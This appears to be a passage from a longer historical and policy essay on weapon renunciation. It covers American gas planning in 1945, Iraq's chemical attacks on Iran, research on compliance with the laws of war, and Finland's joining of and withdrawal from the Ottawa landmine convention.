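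Germany's surrender on 8 May removed this objection. On 29 May Marshall told Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, that gas would help against the last pockets of Japanese resistance. He said it did not have to be the newest or deadliest kind: "just drench them and sicken them". General Douglas MacArthur, the commander in the Pacific, saw no reason to rule out any kind of gas against Japan itself. The United States had by then produced about 135,000 tons of chemical agents and Japan about 7,500. Marshall's planners expected limited Japanese retaliation, mainly against civilians in China, Manchuria and Korea.

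Bernstein argues that the fighting was wearing down American reluctance to use gas. Around the time of Tarawa, about 75 per cent of Americans opposed using it first. By June 1945, close to 40 per cent supported using it. Bombing had already accustomed officials to killing civilians, and Marshall called gas no less humane than phosphorus and flamethrowers. John McCloy, the assistant secretary of war, expected rising casualties to lead the public to demand gas.

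Other officials were less willing to use gas. Admiral William Leahy, the president's chief of staff, reminded Marshall that Roosevelt had categorically ruled out first use. Admiral Ernest King, the head of the navy, had earlier concluded that gas was less effective than the same weight of high explosive, and the air force preferred to keep bombing cities. Apparently nobody brought the plan to President Truman before Japan surrendered in August. Bernstein judges that in mid-1945 the loss of American prestige from breaking the pledge would have outweighed the benefit of gas, which even Marshall called useful but not necessary. But Bernstein thinks Truman might have agreed to use it if the war had lasted into the winter.

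### How many lives gas might have saved

American forces suffered 26,000 casualties on Iwo Jima using the permitted weapons, which included naval guns, bombs and flamethrowers. Gas could have prevented at most that many. If it had prevented half, restraint led to 13,000 additional casualties, including perhaps 3,400 deaths. If it had prevented a tenth, the figures would be 2,600 and about 700. The record does not show which estimate is closer.

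There is good reason to think the saving would have been large, since the garrison could not retreat or bring in fresh troops, and its bunkers and tunnels had survived a long bombardment. But Marshall assumed that the Japanese had working gas masks, so he was counting on gas to exhaust them rather than kill them in large numbers. American infantry would still have had to clear the caves one at a time. In *Poison Gas*, a later exchange of letters, Bernstein accepted that chemical weapons pose serious practical problems, but suggested that the generals worried less about these because they planned to drop the gas from the air, well before their own troops attacked.

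The people who made the most confident predictions had an interest in them. Porter ran the service that would have supplied the gas, and Marshall was recalling a plan that nobody had tried. Their estimates covered only American lives. Marshall expected the gas to push Okinawa's several hundred thousand inhabitants into a remote part of the island, and China's civilians would have faced whatever retaliation Japan could manage.

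The planned invasion of Japan can't be counted among the losses from restraint either, because Japan surrendered in August 1945 and the invasion was not due to begin until November. The United States could have used gas without risking German retaliation only between Germany's surrender on 8 May and Japan's surrender, and the main ground fighting in that period was the last six weeks of the battle of Okinawa. Tarawa and Iwo Jima were fought earlier, so any American lives that gas might have saved there have to be weighed against the danger of German retaliation against the Allied armies in Europe.

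### Iraq's use of gas against Iran

Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980. By 1982 Iran had retaken almost all its territory and gone on the offensive, relying on larger numbers and massed infantry attacks. Iraq began using gas extensively in 1983 to stop these attacks. A declassified American assessment in the archive GulfLINK (1997) distinguishes this early use, meant to prevent defeat and reduce Iraqi losses, from a later phase in which Iraq made gas part of its own offensives.

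Gas did not reliably stop the Iranians. The CIA's *Iran-Iraq* (1986) estimated that it caused about 8,000 Iranian casualties in February and March 1986, but had less effect on the course of the fighting than before. The agency blamed poor Iraqi tactics and the loss of surprise, among other things. During those weeks Iran captured the al-Faw peninsula, Iraq's outlet to the Persian Gulf.

In April 1988 Iraq retook the al-Faw peninsula in 36 hours, and by July it had recovered all the ground it had lost since 1983. The Los Angeles Times' *Iraqis’ Use of Poison Gas Stirs Fears of Proliferation* (1988) reported heavy use of gas in four of the year's major attacks. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper summarising CIA files, reported that four gas attacks each killed between hundreds and thousands of Iranians. Eleven days after the attack on al-Faw began, Allen (1988) told the director of the CIA in *Iraq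 -- Likely Increased Use of Chemical Warfare* that gas had probably "contributed significantly" to the victory.

But Iraq had used gas heavily in 1986 too, and lost. By 1988 it had more lethal gas and a much better army. It had roughly quadrupled its elite Republican Guard, and its troops had rehearsed on models of the ground they were to attack. The United States was giving it intelligence on Iranian positions, while Iran was running out of volunteers. Gas probably helped Iraq win faster and with fewer losses in 1988, but its defeat in 1986 suggests that gas would not have been enough without the other changes.

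Gas may have affected Iran's leaders more than it affected the battlefield. In March 1988 Iraqi forces killed about 5,000 people with gas in Halabja, a Kurdish town in Iraq. Around the same time, Iraq fired 164 long-range missiles at Iranian cities, and about a quarter of Tehran's population fled. *Iraq once devastated Iran with chemical weapons as the world stood by* (Asadzade, 2024) draws on the recollections of Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, then acting commander of Iran's forces. Rafsanjani feared that Iraq would gas Tabriz, a large Iranian city, as it had Halabja, and that Iran could do nothing about it. Ayatollah Khomeini, Iran's supreme leader, listed Iraq's chemical weapons and Iran's inability to neutralise them among his reasons for accepting a ceasefire that summer.

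Asadzade calls gas "arguably decisive" in ending the war, though he believes it has seldom changed the outcome of others. He also mentions Iran's economic troubles, its exhausted manpower and the growing American naval presence, so Khomeini's letter does not prove that gas alone was decisive. But the letter does show that gas can have value beyond the casualties it causes in battle if it threatens cities whose government cannot threaten the attacker's cities in return.

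### Whether Iran held back

Common Dreams' *When the Ayatollah Said No to Nukes* (2014) reports that gas killed 20,000 Iranians and severely injured 100,000, and argues that Iran declined to respond in kind out of sincere religious principle. Zanders points out in The Trench's *Allegations of Iranian Use of Chemical Weapons in the 1980–88 Gulf War* that the Geneva Protocol was no real obstacle to retaliation.

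Eisenstadt (2014), in *What Iran's Chemical Past Tells Us About Its Nuclear Future*, is more sceptical about the role of principle. Khomeini reportedly issued a secret religious ruling against chemical weapons. But according to a 1985 Iranian army book, Muslims could make such weapons for deterrence and had to use them if their enemies did. Iranian officials threatened to retaliate from 1985, and Iran produced mustard gas late in the war. Two Iranian ambassadors later gave both explanations, saying that the religious leadership found it hard to condone gas even as a reprisal and that Iran's primitive capability was no match for Iraq's.

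Religious objections also delayed Iran's retaliation for the bombing of its cities, until Khomeini allowed it on condition that Iranian radio warned the inhabitants beforehand. Iran then fired about 440 rockets and missiles at Iraqi cities and towns, killing and wounding more than a thousand civilians. The religious leadership's scruples affected how Iran retaliated but did not stop it. Eisenstadt also repeats a biographer's account that, in the last months of the war, the Revolutionary Guard asked to use gas and Rafsanjani persuaded Khomeini that Iraq would answer with missiles on Tehran, possibly carrying gas. An expert quoted by the Los Angeles Times summed up Iraq's message as "if you sprinkle us with gas, we will drop a ton on you".

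Iran may not have held back completely. The Wilson Center's *We attacked them with chemical weapons and they attacked us* uses Iraqi intelligence files, captured by American forces after 2003, that record eight small Iranian attacks with lethal or unidentified gas between April 1987 and May 1988. The Iraqis also captured 141 mortar shells and found that the mustard gas in one differed from their own. United Nations investigators could not confirm that Iran had used gas, because Iraqi soldiers may have been exposed to Iraqi gas that blew back or leaked. Zanders doubts that the files change much, because "a few munitions do not make a warfare capacity". Eisenstadt gives the files more weight because they were secret reports meant to inform Iraq's own forces.

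On this evidence, Iran's lack of capability is enough to explain its conduct until about 1987. Iraqi intelligence judged in December 1986 that Iran had no effective gas weapons of its own making. After that, Iran had a little gas but strongly feared Iraqi retaliation. Principle may also have held Iran back in both periods, but it was never the only obstacle, so nobody can tell how much restraint it would have produced by itself.

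Iran's losses therefore better illustrate the danger of having neither gas nor protection against it when the enemy has plenty than what a state loses by not using gas when it could. Iraqi intelligence feared an Iranian gas attack on Baghdad, which was much closer to the front than Tehran. A sizeable Iranian stock in 1983 might have deterred Iraq, although the small one Iran built later did not. Masks and training would have been a cheaper way to prevent many of the casualties.

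### Gas against a modern army

Most of the victims in these wars had little protection, and many of the armies involved were poorly trained or equipped. The historian Bret Devereaux argues in ACOUP's *Why Don't We Use Chemical Weapons Anymore?* (2020) that gas is of little use outside such conditions. He starts from what the political scientist Stephen Biddle calls the "modern system", in which soldiers survive by hiding and spreading out, and attack by moving quickly around the enemy's strong points. This requires expensive equipment, long training and junior officers who can act on their own.

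An army that can afford all this can also afford protection from gas. Devereaux puts the price of a mask and suit at roughly $500, less than that of a soldier's rifle, whereas no soldier can wear anything that stops a one-ton bomb. Gas that lingers on the ground also slows an attacker who wants to move fast. A modern army hardly needs gas against a weaker one, because it already wins easily. In the 1991 war against Iraq, the American-led coalition had 292 soldiers killed in action and the Iraqis more than 25,000. Devereaux believes that states ban only weapons of little use to them, so his test is in effect how much military value gas would add.

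Figures from the First World War only partly support him. The armies used about 124,000 tons of gas and two million tons of high explosive. Estimates of gas casualties range from half a million (Jones, 2015, *Understanding chemical warfare in the First World War*) to more than a million, or between four and eight per ton. The war killed or wounded roughly 30 million soldiers. If shells caused about 60 per cent of these casualties, a common estimate, high explosive caused about nine per ton.

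Mustard gas, which arrived only in 1917, caused more casualties per ton than gas did on average. An official of the US Chemical Warfare Service, quoted in an article reprinted by Old Magazine Articles, put the figure at 29. His service had an interest in promoting gas, but even if explosives had caused every casualty of the war, they would have caused only 15 per ton. Gas was much less lethal, however. One in 29 of those mustard casualties died, and the same article states that 2 per cent of American gas casualties died, against more than 24 per cent of American battle casualties. A soldier in hospital is still out of the battle, but explosives also destroy guns and trenches, which gas leaves intact.

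The American figures partly reflect poor preparation, since the first American units sailed for France without masks or gas training. In *Gas Warfare in the First World War*, the historian Spiers (2017) rejects the common view that gas was a failure. He regards it as a weapon that could not win the war but made other weapons more effective and wore the enemy down. *Re-examining the History of Chemical Warfare* goes further, arguing that the fighting of 1918 proved the value of gas even against protected troops. It cites the American nuclear threat against Iraq in 1991, meant to prevent a gas attack, as a reason to doubt that gas was only a nuisance to trained soldiers. The threat may have been just an easy precaution, but masks and suits do make soldiers slower and more tired, which is what Marshall hoped for on Okinawa.

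The Iran–Iraq War mostly fits Devereaux's argument. Gas was most useful to Iraq when it could not win by manoeuvre and the Iranians had little protection. As Iranian defences improved, according to Asadzade, Iraq turned increasingly to civilian targets. The battles of 1988 count against the claim that gas slows an attacker. The Wilson Center notes that Iraqi infantry in protective suits regularly advanced straight after the gas. But these were rehearsed attacks over short distances, so they are weak evidence about a fast advance of hundreds of miles.

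Iraq did not use gas against the coalition in 1991, so that war is not evidence of what gas does to a modern army. The Pacific islands are a harder case for Devereaux's claim that firepower and training make gas unnecessary. The Americans had both, but Iwo Jima covers only about eight square miles and its garrison was dug in across it, so the attackers could not go around the defenders and had to take their positions one by one.

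## Whether states give up only weapons they do not need

If Devereaux is right that states ban only weapons of little use to them, then how little they lost by giving up gas does not show how much they would lose by giving up a more useful weapon. Statisticians call this a selection problem, because how much states stood to lose helped determine which weapons they gave up, and therefore which cases are available to study.

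Suppose there are ten weapons, and giving up the first would cause a state a strategic loss of 1, the second a loss of 2, and so on up to 10. If governments renounce only weapons with a loss of 3 or less, a historian who examines every renunciation will find an average loss of 2 and no disasters. The average for all ten weapons is 5.5, and the historian's findings would be the same even if the loss from giving up the tenth were 100 instead of 10.

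In 1996, the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom raised a similar objection to research on treaties. They argued that governments may keep most of their treaties because most treaties require little beyond what the governments would have done anyway.

Governments have to decide whether to give up a weapon before they know how useful it would be. If the military underestimates a weapon, the state may give up one it needs. A government may also knowingly accept a military disadvantage for legal or moral reasons. It therefore matters how closely past restraint followed the weapon's military value, and whose estimate of that value guided the decision.

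### Submarines, bombers and gas

Legro's *Cooperation under Fire* (1995) and related articles make the best-known comparison. They examine three limits that Britain and Germany had accepted in some form when they went to war in 1939: limits on submarine attacks against merchant ships, the bombing of civilians and the use of gas. Both countries had all three weapons and were fighting the same war, yet the limits fared very differently.

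The submarine rule was the clearest example. A 1936 protocol, which Britain and Germany had both accepted, generally forbade a submarine to sink a merchant ship until the people on board were in a place of safety. A submarine that obeyed had to surface and give up concealment, its main advantage. On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, a German submarine torpedoed the liner *Athenia* without warning. Germany lifted its remaining restrictions in stages over the following year. Britain began to relax its own in April 1940, during the fighting over Norway.

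No treaty protected cities from bombing. At the start of the Second World War, Britain and Germany had only promised President Roosevelt to spare civilians if their enemies did the same. Even so, they largely left each other's cities alone until May 1940, though by that autumn both air forces were bombing them.

| Limit | Legal basis in 1939 | British military view | German military view | Result |
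|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine attacks on merchant ships | Specific and widely accepted treaty rule | Submarines should support the fleet | Submarines should cut off enemy trade | Germany broke it at once, Britain in 1940 |
| Bombing of civilians | No treaty | Bombing the enemy's homeland could win wars | Bombers should mainly support the army | Held for months, then collapsed |
| Use of gas | Treaty, with a right to retaliate | Gas was a distraction | Gas would slow a fast advance | Held throughout |

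Legro judged the strength of each legal norm by how specific it was, how long it had lasted and how widely states accepted it. The submarine rule was the strongest by these standards and the bombing rule the weakest. The submarine rule was still the first to fail, so legal strength did not decide which rule lasted longest.

He thought military culture, meaning the prevailing beliefs within an armed service about how it should fight, explained the pattern better. He reconstructed these beliefs from planning documents, regulations, exercises and memoirs. The prewar material is especially important, because it would be circular to infer a navy's beliefs from its wartime conduct and then use them to explain that conduct.

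Culture also affected how each side reacted to accidents. Wikisum's *Legro*, a set of student notes on Legro's 1994 article, gives the example of German aircraft that missed their target in August 1940 and dropped a few bombs on London. Churchill answered by sending bombers to Berlin. Hitler had let similar British mistakes pass, because the German air force was less interested in bombing cities. At sea, Britain did not respond in kind to an early German violation, because its navy had little wish to wage submarine war on merchant shipping. Both sides ignored incidents that could have served as a pretext for using gas.

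The real effectiveness of bombing does not easily explain why Britain ended its restraint, because British bombing did not yet work well. In 1940 Germany had the larger air force, so Britain was inviting heavier attacks than it could deliver. British bombing was also far less accurate than its supporters believed. A government study in August 1941 found that only about one in three of the aircraft recorded as attacking their targets had come within five miles of them.

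Germany's submarine campaign is weaker evidence for Legro, because effectiveness and culture both favored it. Britain depended on seaborne imports much more than Germany did. That dependence may also explain the British navy's dislike of submarine warfare, since a country with a huge merchant fleet has good reason to want merchant ships protected. A service's culture may therefore partly reflect what it had found useful. Legro's comparison still somewhat weakens the simple claim that states give up useless weapons, because the services acted on their own estimates of usefulness, which could be badly wrong and slow to change.

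### The American order of December 1941

The United States had helped write the submarine rule and had gone to war in 1917 largely over Germany's submarine attacks. Within hours of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, Admiral Harold Stark, the chief of naval operations, ordered unrestricted air and submarine warfare against Japan. American submarines sank more than half of the merchant tonnage Japan lost in the war. Japan needed those ships to bring in oil, metals and food, so keeping the rule would have greatly weakened the American war effort.

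The order fits the selection argument well, because the rule protected merchant ships that the United States badly needed to destroy, and the United States abandoned it within a day of entering the war. The order fits Legro's theory less well, because it suggests that a service can quickly set aside its habits when it has a strong enough reason. The American navy, much like the British, had trained its submarines mainly to scout for the battle fleet and attack warships, but its planners had concluded during 1941 that a war with Japan would call for attacks on trade.

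Japan's conduct is harder to explain by the value of the weapon. Morrow (2009), in *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, notes that the United States was quite vulnerable because it had to supply its forces across the Pacific in merchant ships. He does not count the American decision among those that would have favoured the violator even if the victim had retaliated. But Japan never mounted a sustained submarine campaign against Allied merchant shipping, because its navy wanted the submarines for use against warships. Japan passed up a valuable use of a weapon it already had, and no treaty held it back, since the American violation had removed any reason to keep the rule. A count of renounced weapons would miss this case, which shows that a military can forgo something useful without regarding it as a sacrifice.

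### The chemical taboo and the realist reply

Richard Price, a political scientist who has written a history of the chemical weapons taboo, gives more weight to moral revulsion. A taboo here is a prohibition that people follow without weighing its advantages and disadvantages each time. Price thinks that gas acquired this status through historical accidents, and that nothing about the weapon made it inevitable. An 1899 international declaration banned poison gas projectiles before any modern army had used them. When Germany began large-scale gas warfare by releasing chlorine at Ypres in April 1915, it argued that it had not broken the declaration because the gas came from cylinders rather than projectiles.

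In BackStory's *Segment from Rules of Engagement*, Price attributes the strength of the taboo against gas more to history than to law. The public grew used to pictures of civilians killed by bombing but never to pictures of civilians choking on gas. The longer armies left gas unused, the more people believed that nobody should ever use it. States that used gas and refused to admit it also strengthened the taboo, because their secrecy implied that using gas was shameful.

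Price (2013), in *Taboo or Not Taboo*, argued that the large gas attack in Syria that year was strengthening the taboo against chemical weapons, since both sides denied responsibility, governments and the public were outraged, and Syria joined the treaty banning the weapons. But if both use and non-use strengthen the taboo, there is a danger that no evidence could count against the theory. The denials show that admitting to using gas would have been damaging, but not that the taboo prevents its use. International investigators later found that Syrian forces had used gas again after Syria joined the treaty.

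Research on public attitudes suggests that the revulsion is real but weakens under pressure. American support for first use of gas rose as casualties in the Pacific mounted, according to the polls that Bernstein collected. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino ran a more controlled test, asking Americans to choose between a nuclear and a conventional strike on a terrorist laboratory. About a fifth preferred the nuclear strike when both were equally likely to succeed, and about half did when it was twice as likely to succeed. Survey answers are a poor guide to what a president would do, but these do not look like evidence of an unconditional taboo.

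Realists, who explain state behaviour by power and interest, can reverse the causation in Price's history. A weapon acquires a taboo by going unused for a long time, and weapons of little use are the most likely to go unused. On this view the taboo results from the low value of gas and does not itself restrain states. Posner, in *James Morrow, Order Within Anarchy*, describes the related logic of the laws of war. Governments obey when the enemy's retaliation would hurt more than a temporary advantage would help. They may break a rule that disadvantages them even if the enemy then breaks it too, and they cannot expect an enemy to keep a rule that disadvantages the enemy. The submarine rule weighed much more heavily on Germany than on Britain, so by Posner's logic one would expect it to collapse early.

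Price and Tannenwald argue in *Norms and Deterrence* that deterrence alone cannot explain the non-use of chemical and nuclear weapons. The American record in the Pacific partly supports them. Even in 1945, when Japan could do little to retaliate, officers who wanted to use gas had to argue for an exception to Roosevelt's pledge not to use it first. A taboo can thus delay the use of a moderately useful weapon, perhaps until a war is over, even if a state facing defeat would abandon it.

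### Compliance across many wars

A few episodes from one war are weak evidence for a general claim, but Morrow and his colleague Hyeran Jo collected data on all interstate wars from 1900 to 1991. Each case is one state's conduct towards one enemy on one subject, such as France's treatment of German prisoners in the First World War. They scored how serious and how frequent violations were, and Morrow combined the two scores into four levels of compliance. Of the 947 cases with usable evidence, 41 per cent showed full compliance, 32 per cent high compliance, 21 per cent low compliance and 6 per cent effectively none.

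The subject made a large difference. The table counts pairs of enemies, using Morrow's data.

| Subject | Pairs of enemies | At least one side violated the rules | Both sides did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | 102 | 23 | 9 |
| Armistices | 34 | 21 | 15 |
| Conduct at sea | 50 | 38 | 16 |
| Aerial bombing | 80 | 60 | 27 |
| Cultural property | 33 | 32 | 29 |
| Treatment of the wounded | 59 | 57 | 40 |
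| Prisoners of war | 85 | 79 | 62 |
| Treatment of civilians | 90 | 88 | 79 |

States have complied best by far with the rules on gas and germ weapons, as the selection argument would predict if these weapons are less useful than bombers and submarines. Morrow offers another explanation, which is that soldiers can use gas only if their commanders issue it, whereas anyone with a rifle can shoot a prisoner. When individuals break a rule, it is hard to tell whether the enemy government still intends to keep it, and the two sides drift into reprisals. Morrow (2007) had already reported in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* that compliance falls as the scope for individual violations grows.

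Morrow's explanation is persuasive for prisoners and civilians. It is less helpful for comparing gas with bombing. Governments control the use of both, yet violations occurred in 75 per cent of the pairs for bombing and 23 per cent for gas and germs. His statistical model does not measure how useful a violation would have been in a given war, so it cannot show how much of that gap is due to military value.

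Part of the gap comes from how the researchers coded the data. They recorded full compliance when specialist histories did not mention gas, and they assumed that any state could have made gas, even if it had none. But for bombing, they left out states without an air force. Some of the 79 pairs with a clean record on gas therefore involved no real choice. However, about 71 of them would have to be excluded for the violation rate for gas to match the rate for bombing, which seems too many for coding to explain the whole gap.

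When states did use these weapons, only one side used them in 14 of the 23 pairs. This fits the earlier evidence from Ethiopia and China that attackers preferred victims who could not retaliate. Morrow also looked at 17 cases in which a state was the first to commit frequent major violations early in a war, although this was unlikely under his model. In at least 11 of them, including Japan's use of gas in China, breaking the rule favoured the violator even if the victim retaliated.

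Across all subjects, the two sides usually behaved alike, and in more than 90 per cent of cases their compliance differed by no more than one level on the four-level scale. Retaliation was also fast, with an estimated chance of nearly five-sixths that a side would follow an enemy's first violation with one of its own within five days. The size of these responses is unknown, and some of the states that responded may have planned their violations anyway.

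In the raw figures, states that had ratified the relevant treaty complied fully about as often (41 per cent of cases) as states that had not (40 per cent). After allowing for other differences, Morrow found that retaliation was stronger and full compliance somewhat more common when both sides had ratified. Ratifying alone was associated with restraint only among democracies.

Sustained restraint towards an enemy that kept breaking the rules was rare, and Morrow lists only 16 cases. In most of them the restrained side had few means of retaliating. North Korea, for example, had only a small air force. He finds only seven cases that look like a deliberate choice, and five of those concern wounded enemy soldiers. Killing the wounded gains an army very little, so most of the seven also fit the argument that states give up only what they do not need.

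*Covenants Without the Sword* (Valentino, Huth and Croco, 2006) examines how many enemy civilians states killed intentionally in all interstate wars from 1900 to 2003. States that had joined the Hague or Geneva Conventions killed no fewer than others. This held for democracies, for wars in which both sides had joined, and with the world wars excluded. States killed more civilians in wars of attrition, in campaigns against guerrillas, in long wars and when they had expansive aims. Valentino, Huth and Croco infer that states kill civilians when they expect it to force an early surrender or to damage the enemy's war production.

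The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Morrow graded conduct on many subjects and found the worst record on the treatment of noncombatants. Valentino and colleagues studied only that subject, by counting deaths. Their main disagreement is over democracies, which Morrow found more law-abiding once they had ratified a treaty. An article in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, *Restraint or Propellant?*, even found democracies more likely than other states to kill over 50,000 noncombatants. Morrow's data suggest that the difference arises partly because democracies conducted most of the century's large bombing campaigns, and there was no treaty on bombing for them to ratify.

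Neither study can fully separate the effect of a treaty from states' reasons for joining it. A state that expects to gain from a forbidden act may stay out of the treaty, or join without intending to comply. The statistics show that rules against useful acts often fail in war, but they cannot show what a state would have lost by obeying them.

### How far selection weakens the record

States seldom suffered after renouncing a weapon, but that is what one would expect if they renounced only weapons they could spare, so average outcomes cannot show whether restraint is safe. The submarine rule is the clearest example. Had the United States kept it against Japan, the historical record would contain a case in which restraint did great strategic harm. The Americans dropped the rule because they foresaw that harm.

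States do sometimes give up weapons that have military value. The United States accepted a risk of real losses by fighting for the Pacific islands without gas, though partly because it feared German retaliation. It could take that risk because it was winning the war. Britain's leaders, facing invasion in June 1940, were ready to break their promise not to use gas first. States seem willing to accept some losses for the sake of restraint, but there is little sign that they will risk defeat for it.

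Armed services can overrate or underrate weapons, as Britain did with bombing and Japan with submarines, so a service's failure to protest at the time does not prove that the weapon it lost had little military value. The more informative cases are those in which a government gave up a weapon that its army was still using and wanted to keep, as many governments did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997.

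## Replacing a banned weapon: anti-personnel landmines

Finland's Defence Forces, like some other militaries, wanted to keep their anti-personnel mines and did not recommend giving them up when the government studied the ban in the early 2000s. Finland joined the ban anyway in 2012, destroyed about a million mines and bought other weapons to replace them. It later decided that these had not fully replaced the mines, and its withdrawal took effect in January 2026. Few governments have been as open about the cost of replacing a banned weapon, so the Finnish case offers an estimate of what a weapon adds beyond the best permitted alternative.

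### What the convention bans, and who stayed outside

The Ottawa Convention of 1997 forbids its members ever to use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, or to help or encourage anyone else to do so. *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle jalkaväkimiinojen käytön, varastoinnin, tuotannon ja siirron kieltämisestä* (2025), the Finnish government's bill to leave the convention, explains that whether the ban covers a weapon depends on what sets it off. The ban applies to munitions on, under or near the ground that explode at the presence, proximity or contact of a person. The convention allows mines that explode under vehicles, even if they carry a device that goes off when somebody tampers with them, and explosive charges that a soldier fires by hand while watching the target.

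A new member has four years to destroy its stocks and ten years to clear its minefields, though it may keep a small number of mines for training in detection and clearance. The ban on use applies "under any circumstances", so a member may not lay mines even if its enemy does. Most parties to the Geneva Protocol, by contrast, had the right to use gas if an enemy used it first.

Governments wanted a complete ban because anti-personnel mines keep killing civilians long after a war. The Red Cross estimated in the 1990s that the mines killed or injured 24,000 people a year. Landmine Monitor, the campaigners' yearly survey, recorded 833 casualties from them in 2023, which was high compared with the previous decade.

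In the spring of 2025 the convention had 165 members, including every European Union country and every NATO country except the United States. The 32 countries outside it also included Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel, Iran and both Koreas. Russia was the only neighbour Finland had reason to fear, so Finland's membership amounted to unilateral restraint.

### What the mines do in a defence

An anti-vehicle mine usually needs 100 to 300 kilograms of pressure to explode, so a soldier can normally walk across a field of them, lift them by hand and open a lane for the tanks behind. An anti-personnel mine explodes under 5 to 50 kilograms, and its main purpose is to stop that soldier. Iraqi engineers in Kuwait in 1991 laid their anti-vehicle mines four or five metres apart and put three anti-personnel mines one metre from each, a pattern that the US Department of Defense's *TAB E* reproduces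 from a captured diagram. Anyone clearing a lane by hand had to deal with the small mines before reaching the large one, while the defenders could shell the stalled column.

The second job is to slow infantry. *Anti-personnel Landmines*, a 1996 study for the International Committee of the Red Cross, cites an estimate that a person crossing a traditional minefield, with three mines per metre of front, has about a one in ten chance of stepping on one. By that estimate, a platoon of thirty would lose about three soldiers and have a 96 per cent chance of losing at least one. After the first explosion, the survivors don't know how many mines remain. They can search the ground, go around it or accept more losses, and the first two take time. Finnish officers call this effect *miinakauhu*, or mine fear. Soldiers who suspect mines may slow down even where there are none.

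Mines also cover ground that the defenders cannot see, such as the far side of a ridge or a stretch of forest. They need no soldier to fire them, and the simple kinds need no battery or radio link. This lets a commander hold a sector with fewer troops. But the ICRC's *Anti-personnel Landmines* (1996) stresses that an enemy can quietly clear a minefield that nobody watches. Unwatched mines therefore mostly delay the enemy and warn the defenders.

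The Finnish government thought anti-personnel mines suited the country well. Finland has rough terrain, few roads and a sparse population, and it relies on conscripts and reservists, who can quickly learn to lay simple mines. The mines were part of a larger system of obstacles that also included anti-vehicle mines, felled trees and demolitions.

### What Finland bought instead

Finland had 1,029,763 anti-personnel mines when it prepared to join the Ottawa Convention. *Jalkaväkimiinakiellosta irtautuminen ja jalkaväkimiinojen käytön, varastoinnin, tuotannon ja siirron salliminen* (Finnish Defence Forces, 2022) divides these into 801,618 small pressure mines, meant to hinder clearance by hand, and 228,145 tube-shaped fragmentation mines. The army destroyed them between 2012 and 2015, except for 16,500 that it kept for training and development.

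Parliament insisted on a replacement programme even while cutting defence spending. The programme received 200 million euros of special funding for 2009 to 2016 and another 100 million from within the defence budget.

| Substitute | Main purpose | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| Drones | Scouting, and watching ground hidden from the troops | Special |
| Anti-vehicle mines with several kinds of trigger | A stronger barrier against vehicles | Special |
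| Anti-clearance charges laid with anti-vehicle mines | Hindering removal by hand | Special |
| More directional fragmentation charges, fired by an observer | Replacing the tube mines | Special |
| Image intensifiers, thermal cameras and thermal sights | Seeing and shooting in the dark | Special |
| Command systems that show where forces are, and target-locating equipment | Directing fire | Special |
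| Heavy rocket launchers | Striking an attacker from a distance | Defence budget |

The ammunition for the rocket launchers included rounds that scatter smaller munitions. Finland never joined the separate treaty on cluster munitions, which might have banned some of these rounds. Staying out of that treaty therefore made it easier for Finland to do without landmines.

The programme cost about 296 euros for every mine destroyed. Giving up the mines cost less than that, because night sights, drones and rocket launchers have other uses, and the army would probably have wanted some of them anyway.

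The programme may even have left Finland better defended. *Statement on the Finnish government proposal to withdraw from the Ottawa Convention*, by SaferGlobe, a Finnish peace and security organisation that opposed withdrawal, reports a wide belief that the armed forces were more capable after Finland joined the convention than before. Linnainmäki (2025), writing with two colleagues at the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, supported withdrawal but suggested that Finland might end up stronger for having joined and then left, since it would have both the substitutes and any new mines.

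An army with both the old mines and the new equipment would have been stronger still. But parliament approved the special funding to replace the mines, and might not have approved it otherwise. Without the ban, the army would perhaps have had a million mines but fewer drones and night sights. Compared with that outcome, joining the ban weakened the army only slightly and may have strengthened it.

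### Two assessments, three years apart

On 8 June 2022, more than three months into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Finland's Defence Forces wrote that they did not see anti-personnel mines as a critical and indispensable capability. They said Finland was still a great power in Europe at building barriers, with several hundred thousand anti-vehicle mines in storage. Some of those mines carried an extra charge to destroy the rollers that tanks push ahead of them to set off mines.

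The Defence Forces' reasoning depended on how Russia clears minefields. Russia mainly clears them mechanically, with rollers or ploughs on tanks, or with explosive charges that rockets throw across the field. Anti-personnel mines have almost no effect against these methods. Russian troops also clear mines by hand, using probes or detectors, and the Defence Forces judged that anti-personnel mines had a great delaying and psychological effect on these troops. They considered the observer-fired charges several times more destructive than the tube mines.

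In its 2025 proposal, the government reached a different conclusion. It accepted that the replacement projects had delivered what they promised, but argued that other systems could not fully replace the mines, because mines work without anyone firing them, close an area for a long time, slow the enemy and cause fear. It considered drones and other new weapons as systems to be used alongside mines, not in place of them. The proposal drew on a new review by the Defence Forces, which found that bringing the mines back would be a necessary addition to Finland's defences.

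The two assessments contradict each other less than they seem to, because a weapon can be dispensable and still do something that nothing else quite does. In 2022 the Defence Forces described drones, sensors and incendiary charges as possible future ways to replace the fear of mines, which implies that the earlier purchases had not fully replaced it. In 2026 the army's inspector of engineers told MTV Uutiset, a Finnish broadcaster, that the mines were "one addition" to the system. The mines' added military value may have looked modest throughout.

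The threat had clearly changed since Finland joined. In 2003 a Finnish working group concluded that the importance of the mines depended on the danger of a large-scale attack, and would shrink if planners stopped preparing for one. The 2012 defence white paper described that danger as small. By 2024 the government wanted Finland to be able to fight a large war for years. In the earlier calculation, the expected loss from lacking a weapon in a war is proportional to p, the probability of that war. If p rises from 1 to 5 per cent, the expected loss becomes five times as large, even though the mines and their substitutes are as good as before.

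The threat explains the change since 2012 better than the change since 2022, because Russia had already invaded Ukraine when the Defence Forces wrote their first assessment. New evidence may explain more of the later change. The government pointed out that Russia turned to large numbers of infantry after its fast mechanised attack failed. The Defence Forces had reasoned in 2022 that anti-personnel mines are weak against ploughs and rollers but strong against people on foot, and by that reasoning Russia's turn to infantry makes the mines more useful.

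A political explanation is harder to rule out. The 2022 statement noted that the Defence Forces had adapted to existing treaties, as one would expect while the government was still committed to the landmine ban. Two weeks before Finland announced its plan to leave, Poland and the three Baltic states had said they wanted to leave too, so leaving was becoming less damaging diplomatically.

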